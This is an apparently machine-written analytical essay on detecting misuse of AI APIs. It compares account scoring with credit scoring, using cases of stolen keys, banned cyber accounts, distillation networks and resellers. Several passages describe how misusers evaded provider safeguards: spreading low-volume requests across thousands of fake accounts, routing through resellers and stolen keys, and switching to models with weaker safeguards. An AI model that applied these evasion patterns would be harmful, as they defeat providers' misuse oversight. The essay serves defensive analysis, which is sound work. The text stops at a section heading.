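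Much product abuse begins when an attacker hijacks an honest customer's account. The industry calls this LLMjacking when the stolen account gives access to AI models. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) describes an attacker who used a compromised cloud identity and a long-term access key to reach a service that offers AI models. The attacker tested the account's permissions, created temporary credentials, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

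CrowdStrike's method suits stolen keys well because the account's owner has left a record of normal use, and the thief departs from it. But a customer who signs up intending to misuse a model has no record of legitimate use to compare with. If the customer misuses the model steadily from the first day, the misuse becomes the baseline. The score's success is therefore stronger evidence that the method can detect stolen keys than that it can detect customers who mean harm.

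Human investigators working through a queue are also too slow to stop some thefts. In its annual review of attacks, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. To stop a theft that fast, a limit on sudden jumps in usage would have to work automatically. The score is better suited to abuse that goes on for days, or to finding afterwards which accounts an attacker used.

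### Facebook's millions of rough labels

Facebook took almost the opposite approach in Deep Entity Classification (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), a system for finding fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts that its other defences had missed. The company had many poor-quality labels and fewer good ones, and it trained the system on each set in turn.

The rough labels came from user reports, simple rules and known waves of attacks. One rule flagged people who sent friend requests too quickly. Together, these sources gave more than 30 million examples of abusive accounts. Reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels and found that 90 to 95% were correct. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network on these labels, with a separate task for each of the four kinds of abuse, so that training on spam could also help it detect scams.

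They then discarded the network's predictions and kept its last internal layer, which reduced more than 20,000 features of an account to 32 numbers. They trained a small set of decision trees on these numbers, using 240,000 accounts that human reviewers had labelled, half of them abusive.

| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour, human labels | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
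| Network features, rough labels only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Network features, rough then human labels | 0.90 | 50% |

The second round of training barely changed the AUC but more than doubled recall at a precision high enough for Facebook to act on. Half the accounts in the test set were abusive, which makes precision look higher than it would be among ordinary accounts. If 5.2% of accounts were abusive, precision at the same cut-off would be only about 51%, unless the published figures already adjust for the difference. In live use, however, reviewers checked flagged accounts for a month and found that at least 97% were abusive throughout. Xu and colleagues estimate that the system lowered the share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8%, a fall of 27%.

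To measure this, Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day. If each review took half an hour, this would take 10,000 hours a day, so the method depends on reviewers being able to recognise abuse quickly.

Most of the 20,000 features describe an account's connections, such as the average age of its friends' accounts or how many accounts share its device. Xu and colleagues deliberately left out the account's own features. In an experimental spam model, whether someone had posted a link became the dominant feature, and the model labeled almost everyone who posted links a spammer. Spammers could also evade the model by putting the link inside a picture. A spammer can easily change how many friend requests they send, but not how many their friends send. Attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier systems within hours, but Facebook saw no sign of this with the new one.

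They also explain why a small trial can miss such adaptation. If a new defence covers only a few accounts, attackers have no reason to change, so the defence looks more effective than it will be after launch. For some kinds of abuse, Facebook keeps a "holdout" group of flagged accounts that it leaves alone until they do something abusive. This confirms the prediction but lets some abuse happen.

An AI provider could use the two-stage method for fraud and bulk abuse, where its many bans can serve as rough labels. In place of friend connections, it could use the payment cards, devices and network addresses that API accounts share. For grave misuse, classifier flags could serve as rough labels, but the first stage would then learn mainly the patterns the classifier already flags. The second stage would still need careful labels. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes,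 in discussing Facebook's system, that people can label abuse only if its effects are visible in some way. Recipients can see spam, but an AI provider may never see what a customer did with an answer.

Facebook's system also works less well on accounts with little activity and few connections, because they provide little data. Xu and colleagues consider this tolerable because such accounts have less effect on a social network. But a customer who wants an AI model's help with a weapon might need only a few dozen requests.

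## What 832 banned Claude accounts can and cannot teach a score

CrowdStrike had 28 confirmed cases to build its score around, while Anthropic has hundreds for attacks on computer systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is enough to measure a score's AUC to within about two points, so for this kind of misuse the shortage of labels matters less than what the labels mean.

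### From banned account to list of techniques

Anthropic's automated safeguards caught some of the accounts and its investigators found others. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how both work. Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Another system summarises single interactions and analyses the summaries as a group, to catch accounts whose requests look harmful only when taken together. Investigators compare signs such as sudden spikes in activity with typical use, and follow up leads from outside the company.

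Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, roughly 2,600 for each of the 832 in the study. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about the malicious activity to classify it, so the sample probably overrepresents people who did a lot and did it openly.

They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the research organisation MITRE maintains. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as reconnaissance. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

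Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to write malware, and 65% used it to hide code from security software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from machine to machine inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, drew on 11 months of the same data and found that most of the malware work involved well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing malware examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the malware observations involved techniques with at most one known example. Data on caught accounts alone can't show whether attackers mostly ask for familiar things or Anthropic's detectors mostly recognise familiar things.

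### How ARiES grades an account

Guru and colleagues graded each account with the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three parts and runs from 0 to 100.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to give the harmful help requested, and access through the API or a coding agent |
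| Impact | 0–30 | High scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible harm |

Claude itself grades technical skill, based on the person's prompts and use of tools.

Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack needs all three to succeed. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to find cases that deserve attention even when one of the three is missing. In one of their examples, a criminal has built working malware but has no known victim. If this person gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, adding gives 60, while multiplying gives zero. In another, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would again give zero because the novice has no bad intent, even though the model has produced something dangerous.

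The drawback of adding is that the result isn't a forecast. Guru and colleagues state that ARiES measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### What marked the highest-risk accounts

Investigators often judge attackers by their technical skill, how many techniques they use and which tools they choose. None of these was closely associated with a high ARiES score.

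Skill is part of ARiES, so Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before comparing skill with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) offers the explanation that the model now supplies expertise attackers used to need. The least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

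About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but their risk profiles were not detectably different from those of accounts that used only the chat window or only the API. This is surprising because ARiES awards more points for the API and coding agents than for chat. Either the difference in points is small, or the chat-only accounts scored higher on other parts of ARiES.

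Lateral movement was a better marker. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Stealing stored passwords and planting hidden backdoors on web servers were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group.

Some of that ten-point gap probably arises because ARiES gives points for harm to victims, and someone moving through a network has a victim. Guru and colleagues corrected for skill but report no similar correction for this. Lateral movement is also rare, affecting 6.5% of accounts. If ARiES scores have a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, a ten-point gap in a group that small gives a correlation of only about 0.17. Lateral movement identifies a few accounts that are worse than average, but it doesn't help to rank the other 778.

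These correlations also don't show how well a signal would separate misusers from honest customers. Most honest customers use no attack techniques, so a count of techniques might separate the two groups well even though it barely ranks the misusers. Skill could look like a weaker signal among banned accounts than it really is, because an unskilled person has to do something else alarming before Anthropic notices.

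### The account that scored 100

The highest score, 100, went to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a state-sponsored spying campaign that the company disrupted in 2025. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Yet it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

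GTG-1002 stood out for the software it built around the model, which connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools. Claude then scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected login keys and used them to reach other systems. People set the overall direction and handled the final download of stolen data. A list of ATT&CK techniques doesn't capture this, because ATT&CK has no number for an AI agent that carries out an attack largely by itself.

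Usage telemetry might reveal an agent working its way through a network, because such an agent makes long runs of tool calls at machine speed, and a provider can log their timing and number without reading them. But a coding agent repairing a large program or a legitimate security firm's automated tests would probably leave a similar trail. A provider with only one example of an attack can't learn which details distinguish it from legitimate work.

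### Drift in half a year

ARiES sorts accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk. In the first half of the study period, about 33.5% of the accounts were at medium risk or above. In the second half, 56.1% were. Lenders have a standard measure for changes like this, called the population stability index. If $p_j$ is the share of cases in band $j$ before the change and $q_j$ is the share afterwards, then

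$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (q_j - p_j)\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

The index is 0.21 when the accounts are split into two bands, low and everything above it, and using more bands could not lower it. A common rule of thumb among lenders is to ignore values below 0.1 and consider rebuilding the score when the index is above 0.25. A lender who saw 0.21 after six months would want to know the cause.

Part of the cause seems to be a change in what attackers asked for. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. Attackers appear to be using Claude at later stages of their attacks. Anthropic warns that lateral movement and similar techniques are already becoming less useful as markers because more people now use them.

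But Anthropic may have caused some of the rise by getting better at detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The same figures would appear, with no change in behaviour, if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching accounts at medium risk or above, relative to low-risk ones. Its models also improved during the year, and because ARiES gives points for what the model can do, the same request could have scored higher in early 2026 than in early 2025.

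If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, adding just nine points to every account would raise the share at medium risk or above from 33.5% to 56.1%.

An ARiES score may not mean the same thing in September as it did in March, unlike a missed loan payment. Anthropic could check this by regrading a fixed sample of old accounts every six months with its current methods and models in mind. If those accounts' scores rose, the grading standard would have changed. This check would require keeping the accounts' records.

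### Severity and likelihood

Lenders calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability that a borrower will default by the amount the lender would lose in a default, called the loss given default. ARiES resembles the loss given default because it grades how bad a case is after Anthropic has decided that it is misuse. It doesn't estimate how likely an account is to be misused.

To estimate the likelihood of misuse, a provider has to compare misusers with honest customers, and Guru and colleagues publish no data on honest customers. Of the banned accounts, 80% misused Claude Code. If 40% of ordinary customers use Claude Code, using it doubles the odds that an account is one of these misusers. If 80% of ordinary customers use it, using it doesn't change the odds, and if 95% do, it lowers them slightly.

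Anthropic has the missing records and could make the comparison itself. The most useful comparison would be with people who do similar things for legitimate reasons. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, also write malware and move between machines. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defensive security workers keep using its models for such tasks, so the company knows who some of them are. A model trained to tell banned accounts from these would have to learn subtler differences than whether an account is used for hacking.

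Even then, the model would partly learn what gets people caught, such as the spikes in activity that investigators look for.

Another difficulty is that classifier scores count directly towards ARiES. A model that used classifier flags to predict ARiES would partly be predicting the classifiers' output from itself, and could look very accurate in a test for that reason alone.

Using only telemetry, without the flags, would avoid this but discard most of the evidence. Intent, skill and harm come largely from what people asked Claude to do. The interface is one of the few parts of ARiES that a provider can read from a usage record, and it didn't distinguish the riskier accounts. Writing malware and moving through a victim's network might both appear in telemetry as long sessions in Claude Code.

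### Bans as labels

A provider that wanted more labels could use all of its bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives totals for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic has updated them every six months since.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
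| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

For the first half of 2026, 0.37% of bans are known to be wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably closer to 0.37%, because an honest customer has much more reason to appeal than someone with thousands of throwaway accounts. But some honest customers give up, and Anthropic may reject some valid appeals. The success rate of appeals tripled within six months, possibly because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned accounts much faster.

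Other companies reverse far more of their decisions. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, though these include decisions about individual posts as well as accounts.

Even if 10% of the labels were wrong, they might be good enough for the first stage of a system like Facebook's, which used rough labels that were 90 to 95% correct. A more serious problem is that the totals mix different kinds of breach, and the mix may have changed. The two editions from 2025 mention only the usage policy, while the two from 2026 add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

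Bans also apply to whole accounts, and some of those accounts may contain little misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian team that used Claude Code to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine may be sensible, but if a provider labelled them all as weapons development, eight of the training examples would be records of ordinary work.

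Stolen API keys mix up the records in another way. The same report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spread requests across many stolen keys to blend in with the rightful owners' traffic. Much of the activity on such an account is the victim's, and a provider would have to label individual requests to separate it from the intruder's.

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of child safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026) and government requests, but not of bans, appeals or reversals. The figures published with its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cover ChatGPT and several other products, but not the API. They count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content, so they don't show how many accounts were banned.

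OpenAI has also suspended users incorrectly. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 notice that the company had restored their access, but the notice doesn't give their number. OpenAI's threat reports describe particular cases, such as the two clusters of ChatGPT accounts in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), but these are too few and too selectively chosen to serve as a training set.

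### Five biological cases

The most serious category, biological weapons, has hardly any labels. Anthropic's September report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains five biological case studies. Anthropic says that the people involved were working scientists and that it doesn't claim they intended harm. Counted strictly, the report contains no confirmed attempt to make a biological weapon, only five cases of research that could support one.

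| Research | Pattern of use | Response of the biological classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible | A platform that served dozens of researchers | Blocked the initial requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | One researcher, with thousands of messages over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | One customer of a reseller, for about an hour | Did not block it |
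| An atlas of venom toxins and a tool to optimise them | One researcher | Largely did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | One researcher | Largely did not block it |

The cases look very different in telemetry. The bird flu researcher left weeks of records. The poxvirus work took an hour inside a reseller's account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days, so it would have barely changed that account's averages.

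All five evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, so a model trained on them would learn to detect people in unsupported regions, most of whom have nothing to do with weapons. The result might resemble Anthropic's own search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The ban records wouldn't help separate the dangerous work from the rest. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, so a provider that labeled accounts by the stated reason for each ban would group them with ordinary customers who had used a VPN to hide their location.

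Five cases would be too few even if they were a random sample, because a feature that appears in all five could be present in only about half of all such cases (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). They aren't a random sample, because Anthropic says it chose the cases in its report for being notable and novel, not typical.

The same report has six cases of conventional weapons work, which would bring the total for weapons to 11. But a model would have only one example each of work on a guided rocket, a defence against torpedoes, a drone swarm, radar jamming, the purchase of restricted goods and research into microwave weapons. In the purchasing case, Anthropic notes that every request looked mundane by itself. The requests included price enquiries, tender documents and searches for suppliers.

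In the chikungunya case, the platform sent its requests through a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic wouldn't keep their content. The classifier could still block a request as it arrived, but investigators couldn't read earlier ones. A score based on telemetry would be most useful for accounts like this, where there is little else to examine, but a provider would also find it hardest to confirm that the score was right for these accounts.

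## One customer behind thousands of accounts: the distillation networks

Credit scoring relies on each file describing the same person over time, and on different files describing different people. An AI provider can't assume either about API accounts, because a customer can open another account in minutes and loses little when the provider closes one.

The clearest example is illicit distillation. Distillation is a standard way for AI companies to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it covertly. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer).

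### Three campaigns

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

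Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily send in a few days. Some later campaigns were spread thinner. Anthropic's September report describes ten days in which Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Xiaomi averaged about 13. A limit low enough to catch accounts sending six requests a day would catch almost every other account too. Alibaba, which ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, used its accounts more heavily, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each.

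The requests look ordinary too. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any company might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

A distiller can keep the volume on any one account low, but it still needs a large total, because a few dozen answers won't train a model. Usage telemetry therefore works better against distillers than it would against a poisoner, who may need only a few dozen answers. Telemetry alone probably wasn't enough to confirm these cases, though, because Anthropic also looked at how repetitive the prompts were and whether they would make good training data. Those checks require the text or a classifier that has processed it. The company hasn't published how much each signal contributed.

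MiniMax also exposed itself by switching models quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A single account switching on launch day isn't evidence of coordination. But if 10% of customers normally switch on the first day, the chance that at least half of a group of 20 unrelated accounts would do so is about one in 140,000. The calculation fails if the accounts have an innocent reason to switch together, such as using a coding tool whose maker has just changed its default model.

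### Denials and objections

None of the three companies responded to requests for comment in February, according to MEXC. The Chinese government responded in July, after US accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement presented by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled US models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. A Fudan University memo describes the American position as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with US interests.

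Other critics doubt that the campaigns were important. In *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it could make a common research method sound like a crime. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that DeepSeek's use of Claude in its training may not have had a substantial effect. A reader commented on Interconnects that the clause against competitive distillation applies to everyone, including American academics.

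The US think tank CNAS takes the opposite view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It cites Lambert's own estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is 23 to 62 times the estimated size of one of the datasets used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. It also argues that competitive companies wouldn't keep paying for something that didn't help. But CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the gain directly, because that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

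Outsiders can't check the attributions either, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the account records. It does report that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms.

For a provider building a score, the dispute is a reason to label membership in a network of fake accounts separately from distillation. Membership is established by sign-ups and payments, whether or not the copying helped anyone. Distillation breaches the provider's terms, and a university could do it from a single account in its own name. A score trained on the February cases would learn to find the fake network but would probably miss the university.

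### A graph of six accounts

To find a network, the provider has to score groups of accounts. It can treat each account as a point on a graph and draw a line between two accounts that share something strangers rarely share. In this invented example, the numbers are requests per day:

```
A (400) --card-- B (350) --timing-- C (450) --metadata-- D (300) ..VPN.. E (900)

F (1,200)
```

Accounts A and B paid with the same card. Traffic from B and C rises and falls together, and C and D have the same unusual identifier in their request metadata. D and E share only a VPN address. F has no links to the others.

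Suppose the provider reviews anything above 1,000 requests a day. If it scores accounts one at a time, it reviews only F, a busy and honest customer. If it joins A, B, C and D, their total is 1,500, so it reviews the group as well. A and D share nothing directly, so the provider can connect them only through B and C.

Suppose an investigator confirms that C belongs to a distiller. The provider can extend that label to linked accounts, but with less confidence the more links away they are. Say the provider is 95% sure that a shared card means a shared operator, 80% sure for timing, 90% for metadata and 11% for the VPN address. If the links are independent, the provider can multiply the probabilities along a path.

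| Account | Over the limit alone? | Chance that C's operator runs it |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% |
| B | No | 80% |
| C | No | Confirmed |
| D | No | 90% |
| E | No | 0.90 × 0.11 = 10% |
| F | Yes | No link |

The figure for the VPN comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose one operator runs 20,000 of a provider's million accounts, and everybody else has one. Two random accounts then have the same operator about once in 2,500 times. A shared signal changes the odds as follows:

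$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{p(\text{shared signal} \mid \text{same operator})}{p(\text{shared signal} \mid \text{different operators})}$$

If 30% of pairs with the same operator share a VPN address, compared with 0.1% of unrelated pairs, a shared address raises the odds that two accounts have the same operator 300-fold. The probability is then still only 11%. A second, independent signal of the same strength would raise it to 97%. Real signals often overlap, because people in one country tend to use the same VPNs and work the same hours, so a second signal usually adds less.

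A shared address can also be strong evidence if the numbers are extreme. Okta found that over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service came from 251 addresses, more than 400 per address.

If the provider treats the VPN link like the others and bans the whole group, it also cuts off E, who did nothing wrong. In a real graph, one misleading link can join two groups of 5,000 accounts.

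### Thousands of labels from one case

Anthropic reported in February that a single reseller network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Confirming misuse by one account in such a network could be enough to label all of them, which seems to solve the shortage of labels.

Confirmed accounts from one distillation network help a provider find the rest of that network. They help much less with finding the next one, because 20,000 accounts opened by the same people with the same software are close to one example repeated 20,000 times. If the provider splits them at random into training and test data, the score's AUC will look very high because the test repeats patterns memorised in training. A fair test uses only networks that have no accounts in the training data.

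That reduces the number of cases again. Between February and September, Anthropic identified distillation by seven Chinese companies. If a provider tested a score on each company in turn, leaving that company's accounts out of the training data, and the score caught six of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 42% to nearly 100%. There may be fewer than seven independent cases, since some of the companies used the same resellers.

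Linking also improves enforcement. Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can remove them together, but it can only remove the accounts it has linked. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

### Borrowers who don't exist

Lenders also have some customers who aren't separate people. A synthetic identity is an invented borrower, often made by combining a real identity number with a false name and address. The fraudster uses it to take out small loans, repays them for a year or two, then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Lenders call this a bust-out, and some people do it in their own names.

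A repayment score is badly suited to catching it, because the payments behind the good record were really made. And since the borrower doesn't exist, there is no identity-theft victim to report the fraud, so the lender may mislabel the loss as an ordinary default and train its next score on it.

The damage depends on how many borrower files one person controls. A lender might have 50 files, each with a $5,000 loan and a 2% chance of default. If each file belongs to a separate person, the chance that ten or more default is about one in 20 million. If one fraudster controls all 50, he can default on every loan in the same week, and the lender loses $250,000.

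The closest parallel in AI to a loan default is a customer who uses an account for a billing period and then gets the bank to reverse the payment. The investigation that skybrian quotes in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* lists this among the ways resellers get cheap access. The provider learns of the reversal, as a lender learns of a missed payment. But a distiller who pays the bill never defaults in this sense, so a score trained on payment alone would rank it among the best customers.

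Building a good record is also cheaper with an AI provider than with a lender. A fake borrower has to repay loans with interest, while a fake API customer can leave an account idle or send a few harmless requests. Okta says one common reason for creating fake accounts is to age them so they look legitimate.

Lenders usually protect themselves by starting new borrowers on a low limit, but a low limit on each account does little against a network. If every new account could send only 100 requests a day, 20,000 accounts could still send 2 million a day. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would take about a week, so the limit has to apply to the linked accounts as a group.

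### One account with many customers

Most of these networks belonged to resellers, which Chinese users call transfer stations. They pool accounts and sell access to people who can't buy it directly or want it cheaper. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and two co-authors, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants do this for a living. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation that found resellers getting accounts through free trials, stolen cards and reversed payments. The investigation also found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, roughly $60.

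*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists the trade's suppliers: account farms, services that provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false credentials.

When people use a reseller, accounts no longer correspond to individual users. Poison Claude, the cut-price service that Okta investigated, had 872 active users and passed each request to one of the accounts in its pool, so one account might hold requests from many users, and one user's requests might be spread over many accounts. The grant application on poxviruses in Anthropic's September report came through an account used by more than a dozen unrelated customers. The graph would still have helped there, because logins to the account came through proxies (relay servers) that a banned account farm had also used. But it would have led Anthropic to the reseller rather than to the customer who wanted the application.

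A cluster of accounts used for distillation can contain several companies' work, as well as a lot of innocent work. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. CNAS notes that transfer stations carry everyday coding, translation and drafting along with the distillation, which makes the traffic hard to tell from normal use. If a provider labelled every request in the cluster as distillation, its score would count ordinary tasks, such as translating a letter, as warning signs.

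Sometimes the people writing the requests don't know that they are using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of one person. That request would appear in the provider's records under an account with a false name, run by a reseller and used by Moonshot, although the customer thought they were using Moonshot's model. A single score for the account can't describe the named holder, the reseller, Moonshot and the customer.

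Many intermediaries are legitimate. Routing services such as OpenRouter give developers one connection to many companies' models and can send the requests under their own credentials. An honest router and a transfer station can look much alike on a graph because both have many users behind a few points. The provider therefore needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as stolen cards or false sign-up details. An honest router can also tell the provider which customer sent a request, if they have agreed to this.

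Some distillation involves no account to score. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the reseller's customers' exchanges.

Each provider also sees only part of the graph. A distiller can divide its work among several companies' models, or reach Claude through a cloud company. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the models' developers. CNAS proposes that providers pool hashes, short codes computed from suspicious signals, so that two companies can find a match without showing each other any prompts. An exact hash changes completely if one word changes, so to catch variations of a prompt, providers would have to hash something more stable, such as its template.

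### Three weeks on a stolen key

When someone steals an API key, the thief's usage and the owner's are recorded under the same account. The September report describes how suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group obtained a target's AI keys by breaking into the target's software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks, and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

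The account's good history belonged to its owner, so an average over the whole account would have hidden the thieves at first. Suppose the owner sends 1,000 requests a day and a thief adds 150. That 15% rise could just be a busy week. But if the owner's requests always come from the same two servers, the 150 from elsewhere stand out. The provider should therefore score each key and traffic source separately, and keep any label for the thief's traffic from spreading to the owner's other accounts.

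Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with access tokens that expire after a short time. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour instead of three weeks. But the customer's software still needs a secret to request new tokens, and a thief who gets that secret can request them too.

### What fell by 90 to 99%

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. That figure measures the data taken, not the share of distillers' accounts that the company detects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the measure as the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, now 10 to 100 times lower than before. These tokens are the working that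 Claude writes out before it answers, and distillers value them more than the answer itself.

许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the post, lists the individual defences, which act on different things.

| Defence | Acts on |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of bans, some within two hours of an attack starting | Accounts |
| Tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning | Accounts |
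| Charges for blocked requests, since 24 September | The cost of trying |
| A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning | Requests |
| Limits on who can reuse or alter the context around Claude's reasoning | Outputs |

Only the first two measures depend on judging accounts. The limits on reasoning could have produced most of the fall even if Anthropic had found no more fake accounts than before, and the company hasn't published how much each measure contributed. The figure also excludes whatever is taken by distillers Anthropic hasn't detected.

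Fast bans could still raise a distiller's costs substantially. Suppose a replacement account costs $5 and sends 850 requests a day, the rate Alibaba's accounts reached at the peak. If the account survives for a month, it adds about 0.02 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the provider bans it after two hours, it adds about 7 cents. One transfer station that CNAS examined already lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

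The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to 许. If that is a share of ordinary requests, honest customers have fewer than 1,000 in every million blocked. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. An AI provider loses money by rejecting a paying distiller, at least in the short run, whereas a lender saves money by rejecting a bad borrower.

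Giving distillers less of the reasoning also doesn't reduce their benefit proportionally. In Anthropic's test, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The second model still solved most of the tasks, though it is unclear how many it could have solved without any distillation.

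Some of the harvesting may have moved to other models. According to the September report, Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to distill the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

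## Acting on a score: identity checks and tiers of access

A lender can offer an applicant with a poor credit score a lower limit instead of refusing them, which caps its possible loss and keeps a customer who will probably pay. AI providers also have responses milder than a ban, and the milder the response, the less evidence they need before using it. They can ask for identity documents, send risky requests to a weaker model, or keep their most dangerous capabilities for customers they have vetted.

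### How sure a provider has to be

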